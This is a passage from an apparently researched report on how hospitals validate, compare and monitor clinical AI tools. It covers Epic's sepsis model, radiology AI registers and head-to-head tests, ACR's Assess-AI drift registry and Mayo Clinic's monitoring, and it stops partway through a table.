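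Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes how the researchers tested the model on the scores of 77,000 hospitalized adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. Based on scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than chance, with only the scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

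This is the most damaging finding about the original model, and it explains much of why Epic and its critics reported such different numbers. The original model used antibiotics as an input. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two county emergency departments in Houston. Across about 146,000 encounters, the median warning time was zero minutes.

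The model's accuracy also depended on the hospital. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University in St. Louis compared its performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. This is probably because very sick patients have abnormal vital signs and blood tests whether or not they have sepsis, so the model has trouble identifying which of them have it. The researchers suggested that the model might be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

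Most of the published evidence comes from large academic centers like Michigan's, whose result may be too pessimistic for a small community hospital. The model's average performance is still poor. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, reviewed independent tests of Epic's prediction tools published through August 2025, and TechTarget reports that they calculated a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

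### The revised model

In October 2022, STAT's *Epic overhauls sepsis model amid scrutiny* reported, from documents STAT had obtained, that Epic had adjusted the model's definition of when sepsis begins and now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. The academic papers were not the only pressure on Epic, since STAT had published its own investigations of the model's false alarms and missed cases. But both changes address criticisms that the Michigan team had made.

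Version 2 came out in November 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic specifies the design and the inputs, and each hospital then trains the model on its own records. The training uses the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes to identify cases.

Independent tests took a while. In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi reported an AUC of 0.90 for the new version in the emergency department of a public hospital, against 0.77 for the old one. A larger test followed in February 2026, when Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's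 from 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

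The thresholds differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. A threshold of 35 catches 60% of sepsis cases at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but it would catch far fewer at Michigan, where catching 60% requires a threshold of 14.

The last row needs explanation. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, so they left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. Counting these patients as missed would lower the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. That would be harsh, since staff often suspect sepsis in such patients as soon as they arrive, but a hospital should know that the model doesn't help with them.

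False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another study, published in June 2026, reports an AUC of 0.86 when counting one result per hospital stay, but 0.62 when judging each prediction separately. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, because alerts arrive one at a time.

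Mass General Brigham tested version 2 silently from March to August 2024. The software calculated scores, but clinicians did not see them. This avoided a weakness of the four-system study, in which live alerts could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89. At a threshold of 9, the model detected 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters. Of those flagged, 11% had sepsis. The median warning time was 3.4 hours.

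The AUC of 0.89 somewhat overstates how well the model performs. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Among patients whom doctors admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

Version 2 seems mostly not to depend on doctors already suspecting sepsis. In the four-system study, AUC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers used scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognized sepsis. Their results are less clear, since the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Version 2 is clearly better than the original, but neither study tested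 whether it saves lives.

### From first use to revision

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Colorado hospitals are running the model |
| February 2019 | The Colorado team publishes its test, including the late alerts |
| April 2020 | Michigan switches off its alerts |
| June 2021 | Michigan publishes the first prominent warning |
| November 2021 | Researchers publish the alert counts from 24 hospitals |
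| November 2022 | Epic releases version 2 |
| February 2024 | Michigan researchers report that the original model follows doctors' suspicions |
| 2025 | First independent test of version 2 |
| February 2026 | Four-system test of version 2 |

Wong and colleagues date the original model's release to 2018, but the Colorado hospitals licensed it in 2017. Counting from 2017, hospitals used the model for about four years before a prominent public warning. Epic released a replacement 17 months after the warning.

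The researchers had some advantages that Watson's users lacked. The software had already stored each patient's score alongside the record of what happened to them, so a hospital could test the model without running a trial or asking Epic for data. Sepsis also shows up within days, whereas it can take years to learn whether a cancer treatment was right. Michigan had staff statisticians, a committee whose job was to question such tools, and academics who advance their careers by publishing.

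The researchers were also a small group who knew one another's work. Andrew Wong worked on the original Michigan study, the 24-hospital study and the 2026 test. Sayon Dutta of Mass General Brigham contributed to the 24-hospital study and later led the silent test in Boston. Patrick Lyons worked on the 24-hospital study while in St. Louis and on the four-system test while in Oregon. In the four-system test, each site did its own analysis and shared only the figures, so the group could pool results without moving patient records. This professional network works well, but few hospitals have anyone in it.

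Most of the delay came before anyone published. Michigan's data ended in October 2019, and the paper appeared 20 months later, after the pandemic had begun. Epic's figures may also have reassured customers who had no easy way to check them. An editorial published with the Michigan paper, from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente, urged health systems to employ data scientists who can test such models. It warned that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models on their own. Version 2 is more complex, and the hospitals that have tested it were large institutions with research staff.

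Many hospitals kept the original model despite the news. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* calls it a technical flop and reports that doctors tuned out its alerts or hospitals turned them off. Epic reported that 125 organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2 in May 2025. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had version 2, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

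Michigan, which published the best-known criticism of the original model, went back to it and was still using it more than three years after publication. All four health systems in the 2026 study used the original model for live alerts until they switched to version 2, and Michigan's data on version 2 begin in November 2024. Michigan's reasons are unclear, but it may have judged a weak alert to be better than none. Installing version 2 also requires matching its inputs to local records, training it and choosing a new threshold, which is a lot of work for a small hospital's informatics team.

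### What vendors can stop customers from saying

Contracts for health record software used to contain confidentiality terms that critics called gag clauses. Depending on the wording, they could prevent a hospital from sharing screenshots with other users or describing a fault in public. In 2016, Congress told the health department to require vendors to give up most such restrictions to get their software certified. ONC issued the rule in 2020 (45 CFR 170.403), and vendors had to comply from April 2021.

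ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) lists the subjects that the rule protects people's right to discuss, including the software's usability and security, users' experiences with it, and the way a customer has used it. A hospital that publishes a model's error rate on its own patients is presumably describing its experience, so the rule should cover it. Vendors may still limit some disclosures, such as those of source code and other parts of the software that users do not see. A vendor could perhaps use that exception to keep a model's formula confidential, but not to hide how often its alerts are wrong. Vendors may not place any restrictions on reports of safety hazards to government agencies or patient safety organizations.

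It is unclear whether the rule helped in Epic's case. The Michigan paper came out two months after vendors had to comply, but the team had collected its data well before then. Epic did not forbid all publication even before the rule, since the Colorado team published in 2019 with an Epic employee as a co-author. There is also no public sign that Epic tried to stop the Michigan study, which quoted accuracy figures from Epic's internal documents. The rule probably matters more to a hospital with no press office or university lawyers, where staff might otherwise read a confidentiality clause and decide to say nothing.

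The protection was still in force on August 13, 2026, according to *§ 170.403 Communications* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. HTI-5 mainly covers what certified software must do, while section 170.403 governs how vendors treat their customers.

The rule's main gap is that it binds only companies that seek certification, as Epic does for its health records. It would probably not have helped the oncologists who used Watson. A company that sells only an AI scribe or a chatbot, with no certified product, can still put a gag clause in its contracts.

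## European radiologists check the evidence for products on sale

Hospital researchers tested Epic's sepsis model only after hundreds of hospitals had switched it on. Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, have tried to help hospitals while they are still deciding what to buy. The Radboud researchers started a public list of radiology AI products, reviewed the published evidence for them, and tested several on the same set of X-rays.

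Vetting before purchase makes particular sense in radiology. Epic's model came with the record system, but a hospital that wants software to find nodules on chest X-rays can choose among many competing products. To sell one in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark, which indicates that the product meets EU requirements. A buyer cannot tell from the mark how accurate the product is. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) points out that EU law requires clinical evidence for every AI product, but manufacturers don't have to make it public. Published studies are often the only evidence a hospital can see.

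### The Health AI Register

The Radboud group's website was originally called AI for Radiology. At its launch, it aimed to describe every CE-marked AI product for radiology, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *New website aims to help radiologists find AI software*. Romion Health, a consultancy co-founded by Kicky van Leeuwen, now runs the site as the Health AI Register. Van Leeuwen led the original project as a PhD candidate. According to *Startup spotlight • Romion Health*, a profile by the company's business incubator, UtrechtInc, PhD candidates are helping to extend the register to radiotherapy, pathology and cardiovascular care.

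It is unclear who pays for the register. Romion sells advice and training to healthcare organizations and does not resell AI products, which removes one conflict of interest. But the register depends on vendors for information. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021) that they built the site from specifications supplied by vendors, which covered the type of scan, the product's main task, its regulatory status, how a hospital installs it and how the vendor charges for it.

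An older version of the site, Grand Challenge's *Radiology*, listed 244 products. Labels on each entry showed whether the information came from the vendor or from public material, and whether the product's certification was verified. ChestView, which looks for abnormalities on chest X-rays, had a description from its vendor but no verified certification. Checking a certificate only establishes that a product is legally on sale, so the researchers had to search the medical literature to find out whether anyone had shown that the products worked.

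### What the published studies cover

Van Leeuwen and colleagues first reviewed 100 products from 54 vendors, using papers published up to May 2020. They found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of the products. Antonissen and colleagues, who include van Leeuwen, repeated the review with 173 products from 90 vendors and papers published up to March 2023. By then, 66% of products had at least one peer-reviewed study.

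Both teams sorted the studies with a six-level scale, adapted from one that Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991:

- Level 1: the software is technically feasible or could be useful in the clinic.
- Level 2: the software is accurate when tested by itself.
- Level 3: it improves or changes radiologists' diagnoses.
- Level 4: it changes decisions about treatment or follow-up.
- Level 5: it affects patients' health, for example their survival.
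- Level 6: it is worth its cost to society.

The table gives the highest level that any study of a product reached. The last two columns cover only the 85 products that appeared in both reviews.

| Highest level of evidence | All 100 products, 2020 | All 173 products, 2023 | Same 85 products, 2020 | Same 85 products, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No published study | 64% | 34% | 61% | 19% |
| Levels 1–2 | 18% | 35% | 19% | 39% |
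| Levels 3–6 | 18% | 31% | 20% | 43% |

Much of the improvement came after the products were already on sale. In 2020, 61% of the 85 older products were on the market without a published study. The figures imply that about half of the 88 products added since then had none in 2023. A hospital that buys a new product therefore often has to rely on the vendor's claims.

The studies vary in quality. Antonissen and colleagues checked the author lists, funding and disclosures of 421 papers that were new since the first review, and judged 188 of them (45%) to be independent of the vendor. The earlier figure was 49%, and the difference could be due to chance. Only 16% of the new papers described prospective studies, which follow patients from the start of the research instead of using old images. About a quarter addressed level 3 or higher, the same share as before.

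These counts can make a product look better supported than it is. A single accuracy study by the vendor's own staff can move a product out of the top row of the table, and 39% of products had only one to three papers. The researchers also sorted papers by what they measured, so a product can reach a high level with an unimpressive result. But an unpublished product is not necessarily a bad one, since its manufacturer may have given a notified body good evidence that outsiders cannot see.

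The second review is also out of date on breast cancer screening. Antonissen and colleagues name two large studies of AI in this area, MASAI and PRAIM, that appeared after their search ended. They add that such strong evidence is still mostly confined to breast imaging. At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, Daniel Pinto dos Santos, a radiologist at the university hospitals of Cologne and Frankfurt, said that doctors find it "very challenging" to start studies of that size. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that some radiologists there wanted national authorities or the EU to pay for them.

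### Project AIR: several products, the same images

Even good studies of two products are hard to compare if they used different patients. The Radboud researchers set up Project AIR to solve this problem by running competing products on the same images. They invited vendors that had CE-marked products on the market between June and November 2022 for either of two tasks. One was finding lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancer, on chest X-rays. The other was estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors assess growth problems.

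The images came from seven Dutch hospitals. Project AIR's *commercial AI for bone age prediction on hand XR*, the project's results page, describes the two tests:

| | Lung nodules | Bone age |
|---|---|---|
| Products tested | 7 | 2 |
| Patients | 386 | 326 |
| Correct answer set by | A chest radiologist, using CT scans | Three to five expert readers |
| Human readers for comparison | 17 | 14 |
| Images the humans read | 140 | 95 |

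The researchers kept the images confidential. Oxipit, one of the participating vendors, confirms that vendors had no control over the data. A vendor that had seen the images could have trained its product on them, which would have made the result worthless. Confidentiality also lets the researchers reuse the images when a vendor releases a new version.

On the lung images, the human readers had a mean AUC of 0.81, where 1.0 would be perfect. Four products did better than that, according to MedImaging:

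| Product | Vendor | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Insight CXR | Lunit | 0.93 |
| Annalise Enterprise CXR | Annalise.ai | 0.90 |
| ChestEye | Oxipit | 0.88 |
| Milvue Suite-SmartUrgences | Milvue | 0.86 |

The other three were InferRead DR Chest from Infervision, AI-Rad Companion Chest X-ray from Siemens Healthineers and Med-Chest X-ray from Vuno. The researchers found no evidence that these performed differently from the readers. The readers included radiologists still in training, so beating their average is a modest standard, but buyers could learn from the test that some products were clearly better than others.

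For bone age, the researchers tested BoneXpert from Visiana and Med-BoneAge from Vuno. Their typical errors were 0.57 and 0.63 years, compared with 0.68 for the human readers. The products did about as well as the readers, which may be all a hospital needs from software that saves a radiologist time. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* is therefore misleading when it describes them as having fallen short.

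### The vendors that stayed away

The Project AIR researchers tested nine of the seventeen eligible products. Several vendors declined to take part. AuntMinnie names the nine products but not the other eight, so its readers cannot tell which vendors declined. Vendors that expect to do well have more reason to volunteer, so the published results may make the market as a whole look better than it is.

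A vendor's refusal is still weak evidence against its product. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection*, a separate test on children's X-rays, names the vendor that declined as AZmed, the French company that makes Rayvolve. Yet Luiken and colleagues found that Rayvolve had high sensitivity when they compared it with two other fracture products, according to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head*. All three products did worse on complicated cases, such as patients with several fractures.

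The Radboud group planned to test fracture products next. In September 2024 it announced a second round for lung nodules. Besouw (2024), in *Lung nodule detection on X-ray*, invited the original vendors to submit updated versions and new vendors to join. Project AIR now asks vendors to package their software so the researchers can run it on a cloud service. It doesn't appear to have published results from either round yet, so its public findings still describe software from 2022.

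### A test on ordinary hospital patients

In a more recent comparison, Ahmed Maiter and colleagues in Sheffield, England, ran seven CE-marked products on chest X-rays from 5,235 patients. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports the results. Four of the seven vendors had also taken part in Project AIR, where products from three of them outperformed the human readers.

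The two studies had very different mixes of patients. In Project AIR, 144 of the 386 patients (37%) had a nodule, Diagnostic Imaging reports. According to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*, the Sheffield patients had X-rays for any reason, and only 72 (1.4%) had a confirmed lung cancer that was visible on the image. The Sheffield mix is much closer to what a hospital would see in daily use.

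| | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% |
| Patients without cancer correctly cleared | 58.9% | 98.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% |

The least sensitive product found 15 of the 72 cancers, and the most sensitive found 56. For the product with the lowest positive predictive value, about one flagged patient in 67 had cancer. The products gave between 10 and 2,039 more false positives than the radiologists' reports. If a hospital sent every flagged patient straight for a CT scan, its choice of product could add thousands of scans.

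Some of this variation probably arises because vendors set different thresholds. Maiter and colleagues suggest choosing a product based on how it will be used. A hospital that sends flagged patients directly to CT needs few false alarms, while one that uses the AI to decide which X-rays radiologists read first may prefer high sensitivity. The study covered one hospital and one X-ray system, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the range is so wide that hospitals clearly can't rely on a CE mark to judge whether two products are interchangeable.

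### The Royal College's list of users

The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for radiologists and cancer doctors, keeps a different kind of register, which records where hospitals have installed AI. The UK health department funded its development, and hospital staff add products through an online form. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, noted that participation was voluntary and the register did not collect performance data.

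Such a list can still help a buyer find a hospital that already uses the product and ask about it. A hospital that discovers a fault could also use the list to warn others that have the software. Both uses depend on how many hospitals fill in the form. According to Chow and colleagues, a 2023 census found that 54% of UK trusts and health boards were using AI tools in radiology.

On the Royal College of Radiologists' *Registry of Regulatory Approved Radiology and Diagnostic AI Technologies* form, hospitals also report preparatory steps such as internal validation and clinical risk review, or answer "none". The College keeps those answers private, which may encourage honesty, but other hospitals would learn a lot from knowing which peers had tested a product locally.

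The Royal College of Radiologists has since expanded the register to include cancer departments, and last updated it on April 30, 2026. The College now presents the register as a way to track AI's effects as well as where it is used. On its *AI registry* page, it invites National Health Service staff to describe, in strict confidence, how a tool has affected them and their patients. But the College still calls the register "a listing only" and stresses that inclusion is not an endorsement. Buyers can see who uses a product, but not how accurate it has been.

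### Problems that appear after purchase

This vetting can identify products with no published evidence to support them, and head-to-head tests can identify those that perform worse than their rivals. Neither can replace local validation. Project AIR's images, for example, all came from Dutch hospitals, and Chow and colleagues point out that even a change of scanning protocol can reduce a model's accuracy.

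Software updates are harder to deal with, because the hospital may have vetted a version it no longer uses. Version 2.6.0 of Veye Chest, a lung imaging product from Aidence, introduced a bug that the company later fixed, according to *Regulatory information* from NICE, the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS. A hospital could have tested the previous version thoroughly and still received the bug. In this case there was an official safety notice, but a vendor can only report a fault that it or a customer has found.

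Updates can also make a product better than its old test results indicate. The three lung nodule products that did no better than Project AIR's readers may have improved since 2022, so a buyer who rejected them today because of that test could be making a mistake.

In *Kicky van Leeuwen*, a 2025 interview in European Medical Journal, van Leeuwen now argues for checks after installation as well, because of drift. EU law already requires vendors to monitor their products in use, but they do not have to publish what they find. The American College of Radiology has begun to pool monitoring data from hospitals in the United States.

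### Do buyers use the evidence?

There is little direct evidence that hospitals choose products this way. The clearest sign of official interest is in Norway, where the Directorate of Health cites the register in *Identify current AI systems*, its guidance on finding AI products. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a study of how little vendors disclose, also used the register to select its 14 higher-risk products. Van Leeuwen told the European Medical Journal that Romion leads the introduction of AI in a national breast cancer screening program, so at least one large buyer has wanted the group's expertise. That work is paid consultancy, though, and most hospitals will have only the free website.

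Van Leeuwen and colleagues surveyed Dutch radiology departments each spring from 2020 to 2022. AuntMinnieEurope's *Which radiology AI tools are the Dutch using clinically?* reports that more than a third were using AI in clinical practice and the main obstacles were cost and IT difficulties. Departments may well have looked at the evidence, but it does not seem to have been their main reason for not using AI.

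Katarzyna Markiewicz-Barreaux, the founder of another European platform for assessing healthcare AI, argues that buyers still lack a practical way to compare products (RVO, *Healthcare organisations need reliable AI*, a Dutch government page checked in June 2026). She has a competing service to promote, but Project AIR's only published results are for 2022 software, which supports her claim.

Vendors seem to care about the results. Oxipit has publicized its Project AIR score on its website, so a good result has some marketing value. The project's researchers thought it "conceivable" that radiology departments would one day refuse to buy from vendors that had not taken part in such tests. Declining would cost a vendor significant sales only if many departments, or a few very large buyers, insisted on participation.

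## Radiologists pool data to detect drift

A hospital that tests an AI tool before buying it still doesn't know how the tool will perform once a new scanner arrives or the vendor updates the software. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for American radiologists, set up a registry called Assess-AI to monitor imaging AI in daily use. Hospitals submit their AI results and radiology reports, and ACR calculates how often the two agree. Pooling makes sense because one hospital often sees too few cases to tell drift from chance. But ACR does not appear to have published a case so far in which the registry detected drift. The best-documented failures come from the Mayo Clinic, which monitors tools it built itself.

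### How Assess-AI works

ACR launched Assess-AI in November 2024. Thousands of imaging facilities were already sending data to other ACR registries, on subjects such as radiation doses and mammography, so many hospitals had some of the necessary software.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull, on head CT scans. The AI marks each scan positive or negative, and a radiologist writes a report. To join the registry, the hospital installs a program called ACR Connect, which runs on its own server or in a private cloud and links to its image archive and reporting system. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the program sends the AI result, the report text, the patient's demographics, and technical information about the scan. The hospital is responsible for removing anything that identifies the patient, though ACR supplies tools for this and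 staff can preview the data before it leaves. The only protected health information the registry requires is the date of the scan.

ACR then uses a large language model to turn the report into an answer it can compare with the AI's, because radiologists write in free text and phrase things differently. It gives the model the report and a question, such as "does the radiologist report intracranial hemorrhage?", and instructs it to reply "positive" or "negative". ACR calls the reply "surrogate ground truth" because it comes from a language model and no radiologist has confirmed it.

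ACR then calculates concordance, the share of scans on which the AI and the report agree. Each hospital gets a dashboard that compares its rate with the national rate and the rate at similar facilities, which ACR groups by region, type, trauma level and urban or rural location. Staff can also follow the rate over time and break it down by scanner and software version.

If concordance falls, the hospital has to find out why, because ACR does not know who the patients are. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), a guide for hospital administrators by two ACR staff members and an officer of the College, describes the procedure. The hospital keeps a key that links each record to the patient. A reviewer there uses an application called Forensics to look at the scan, the report and the AI's output together, judges why they disagree, and can send feedback to the registry.

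Joining costs $500, plus a participation fee that ranges from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for those with more than 55 radiologists and more than 55 locations. That is far less than a data scientist's salary. The staff time needed to connect the systems and review disagreements probably costs more than the fees.

### No published catch so far

In May 2026 ACR announced a paper about Assess-AI in its own journal, the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. According to the announcement, the paper covers the registry's design, infrastructure and functions. The announcement lists 12 uses of AI that the registry can monitor, including the detection of blood clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs and neck fractures, but it gives no figures for concordance, errors found or drift.

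Coombs and colleagues give a hypothetical example of drift, in which concordance drops after a scanner's software upgrade and staff find the cause by filtering the results by scanner and version.

It is also unclear how many hospitals take part. *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, an undated Radiology Business article written after the launch, reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were signing contracts or getting set up. The number has probably grown since. Four health systems can include many hospitals, but a benchmark for one vendor's product is only useful if several of those hospitals use that product. Coombs and colleagues advise administrators to compare their results with peers "when available", which suggests that a comparison is sometimes unavailable.

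The registry may have caught problems that nobody has written about. Hospitals see their own dashboards and have no duty to publish what they find. Catching a problem this way would help those hospitals' patients but do little for other users of the same product. ACR's public descriptions mention benchmarks and performance reports for developers, but no procedure for warning other hospitals when one finds a fault.

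### How many scans it takes to detect drift

An invented example shows when pooling helps. A hemorrhage tool has always caught 90% of bleeds, and its sensitivity then falls to 80%. The hospital doesn't want an alarm every time it has an unlucky month, so it sets the alarm to go off only when the measured sensitivity is three standard errors below 90%. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a measured figure. For a sensitivity of *p* measured on *n* scans that show a bleed, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.9, that comes to 0.3/√*n*. The drop of 0.10 reaches three standard errors when

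0.10 = 3 × 0.3/√*n*

which gives √*n* = 9, or 81 bleeds. A hospital with ten a month needs about eight months to see that many. Even then the alarm has only about an even chance of having gone off, since the measured figure could by luck be somewhat above 80%.

Ten such hospitals that pool their data see 100 bleeds a month. The time they need depends on how many of them have the problem:

| Whose data | Who has drifted | Drop in measured sensitivity | Bleeds needed | Time |
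|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | That hospital | 10 points | 81 | 8 months |
| Ten hospitals, pooled | All ten | 10 points | 81 | 25 days |
| Ten hospitals, pooled | One of the ten | 1 point | 8,100 | Almost 7 years |

In the last row, nine hospitals stay at 90% and one falls to 80%, so the average is 89%. Detecting a drop one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many bleeds.

Pooled data are therefore good for finding faults that all users share, such as a bug in a software update. Pooling makes a fault at a single hospital, say after it changes its scanning protocol, harder to find because the other hospitals' good results hide the bad ones. It is better to look at each site separately and then compare it with its peers to help identify the cause. If its rate has fallen and theirs have not, the staff should check their own scanners and patients before they call the vendor. But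 the comparison does not make detection faster, and a small hospital with two bleeds a month would still need more than three years to notice a local fault this way. If the problem affects one model of scanner, the registry could pool data from only the hospitals that own that model, because it collects the necessary equipment data.

The example counts only scans that show a bleed. A hospital that measures concordance across all its scans will need far more scans to detect the same drift, because most scans are normal. If 5% of scans show a bleed, a 10-point fall in sensitivity lowers overall concordance by only half a point. If the tool correctly clears 95% of the normal scans, the hospital would need about 17,900 scans to trigger the alarm. If it counted only the bleeds, it would need 81, which it would find in about 1,620 scans. Hospitals should therefore track concordance separately for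 the scans that radiologists report as positive.

Staff may also mistake a low positive predictive value for drift when the condition is rarer among their patients than in the data behind the product's FDA clearance. Coombs and colleagues say this difference is common. The registry records how often each condition occurs, so a hospital can check for this before concluding that the software has drifted. ACR has also added a calculator to its website that predicts a product's errors from how common the condition is locally.

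### Radiology reports are not the truth

The usefulness of concordance depends on the quality of the reports and of the language model that reads them. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tried a similar method on 29,766 head CTs from 14 American hospitals. A commercial tool from Viz.ai had checked the scans for hemorrhage and flagged 1,469. Nine language models then read the radiologist's conclusion for each scan and decided whether it described a new bleed.

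Two of the researchers, both radiologists, read 1,726 of these conclusions. In 236 (14%), the wording was too ambiguous or incomplete for them to tell whether the patient had a new bleed. Some, for instance, stated only that nothing had changed. On the clear reports, the best two language models had an AUC of 0.78 against the radiologists' reading, and the smallest model had 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The models often counted bruises on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, partly because the instructions did not explain the difference well enough.

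These results make the method look worse than it is. The radiologists read every report on which the AI tool and the majority of language models disagreed, but only a small sample of the rest, so unclear reports and model errors were overrepresented. Flanders and colleagues also describe a larger study by Rohren and colleagues, which covered 332,809 head CTs from 37 radiology practices. Rohren's team checked 200 randomly chosen scans that the AI had flagged, and found that the language model had misread one report and that none of the reports were ambiguous. They had refined their instructions to the model on real reports beforehand, which probably helped. But because they checked only flagged scans, their results provide little evidence about bleeds that the AI missed.

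The choice of language model also affects how accurate the AI tool appears to be. Flanders and colleagues scored the Viz.ai tool on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reports and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the same scans, the tool scored 0.52 when GPT-4o alone read the reports and 0.57 when the readings were decided by a vote of all nine models. If ACR replaced its language model, concordance could change at every hospital at once and look like a fault in the AI. ACR could rule this out by running the new model on old reports. It acknowledges that language models can hallucinate and be overconfident, and says it tests its prompts and monitors the models' performance.

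A more serious problem is that the radiologists in this study could see the AI's result before they wrote their reports, as they usually can in practice. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed and the AI misses 20. Radiologists working alone would have caught all 20, but with a negative AI result in front of them they overlook five. The reports now contain 95 bleeds, of which the AI flagged 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 84% when it is 80%. The five unreported bleeds count as agreements, so a reviewer who opens only the disagreements will never see them.

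A tool's concordance with radiologists' reports looks better the more the radiologists defer to it. A hospital can partly correct for this by having a radiologist who has not seen the AI's answer reread a random sample of scans, including some on which the AI and the report agreed. It could also check later scans or diagnoses for bleeds that everyone missed. Both checks take time, which departments are short of.

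The problem may get worse with AI that drafts the whole report, which ACR said in July 2026 it was working to include in Assess-AI. A radiologist who edits a draft is even less independent of the AI than one who sees a positive or negative flag. ACR will need some other standard of comparison, or at least a record of what the radiologist changed.

### What most departments do

Automatic comparison with reports has weaknesses, but it is more than most departments were doing in 2024. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists between April and June of that year, ten in Europe and six in the United States. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The most common method was to compare the AI's results on old scans with the reports by hand. Only one radiologist, in the United States, used software to read the reports.

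Some departments relied on radiologists to flag mistakes as they worked, by saving the scan to a special folder, scanning a QR code that led to a form, or clicking a button to agree or disagree with the AI. The interviewees had a low opinion of the button. Busy radiologists skip it, and one interviewee said that "you often click the errors rather than the normals", so the clicks can't be used to calculate an error rate. Another said it makes little sense to have radiologists click a button for every scan when AI is supposed to save them work.

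One advantage of flagging, though, is that somebody looks at the errors and discusses them. In some departments, a radiologist with time set aside to review the flagged cases explained to colleagues what had caused the AI's errors and passed the cases on to the vendor. One radiologist found that people keep reporting errors only if they regularly hear what came of their reports.

The most common complaint was a lack of time and money. One radiologist had done the monitoring unpaid. Vendors varied in how much they helped. One radiologist said the vendor had not suggested a way to monitor its product or set up a channel for feedback. The same radiologist wanted a definition of an "AI adverse event", because without one nobody knows what to report. Some also distrusted the automatic approach. One said that if a language model reads the reports, "you have two variables", meaning that either the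 AI being monitored or the language model could be wrong.

Ordinary departments probably monitor less than these 16 did. Chow and colleagues looked for radiologists with experience with AI or an interest in it, and fewer than half of the 36 they approached took part. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's. Both findings are old for this field, and more departments have moved from testing AI to using it, so monitoring may have become more common.

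### Failures at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic, at the other extreme, has its own AI developers. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team there monitors 17 imaging tools that Mayo built and deployed. Together the tools run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs, measure them or improve images rather than make diagnoses. Before systematic monitoring began in spring 2024, the team often learned of a problem when a radiologist complained that a result was missing.

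Now the team receives automatic alerts about technical failures every day and reviews each tool's use every week. It also holds a yearly review that includes comments from users. Cook and colleagues report four problems that this turned up:

| What the team noticed | Cause | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that maps nerve fibers in the brain stopped running | Someone had changed the label on the MRI images, so the software no longer sent them to the tool | Ran the tool on request, then updated the routing rules |
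| A tool that outlines the prostate stopped running | Changes to the computer systems | Retired it, because Mayo already had an alternative |
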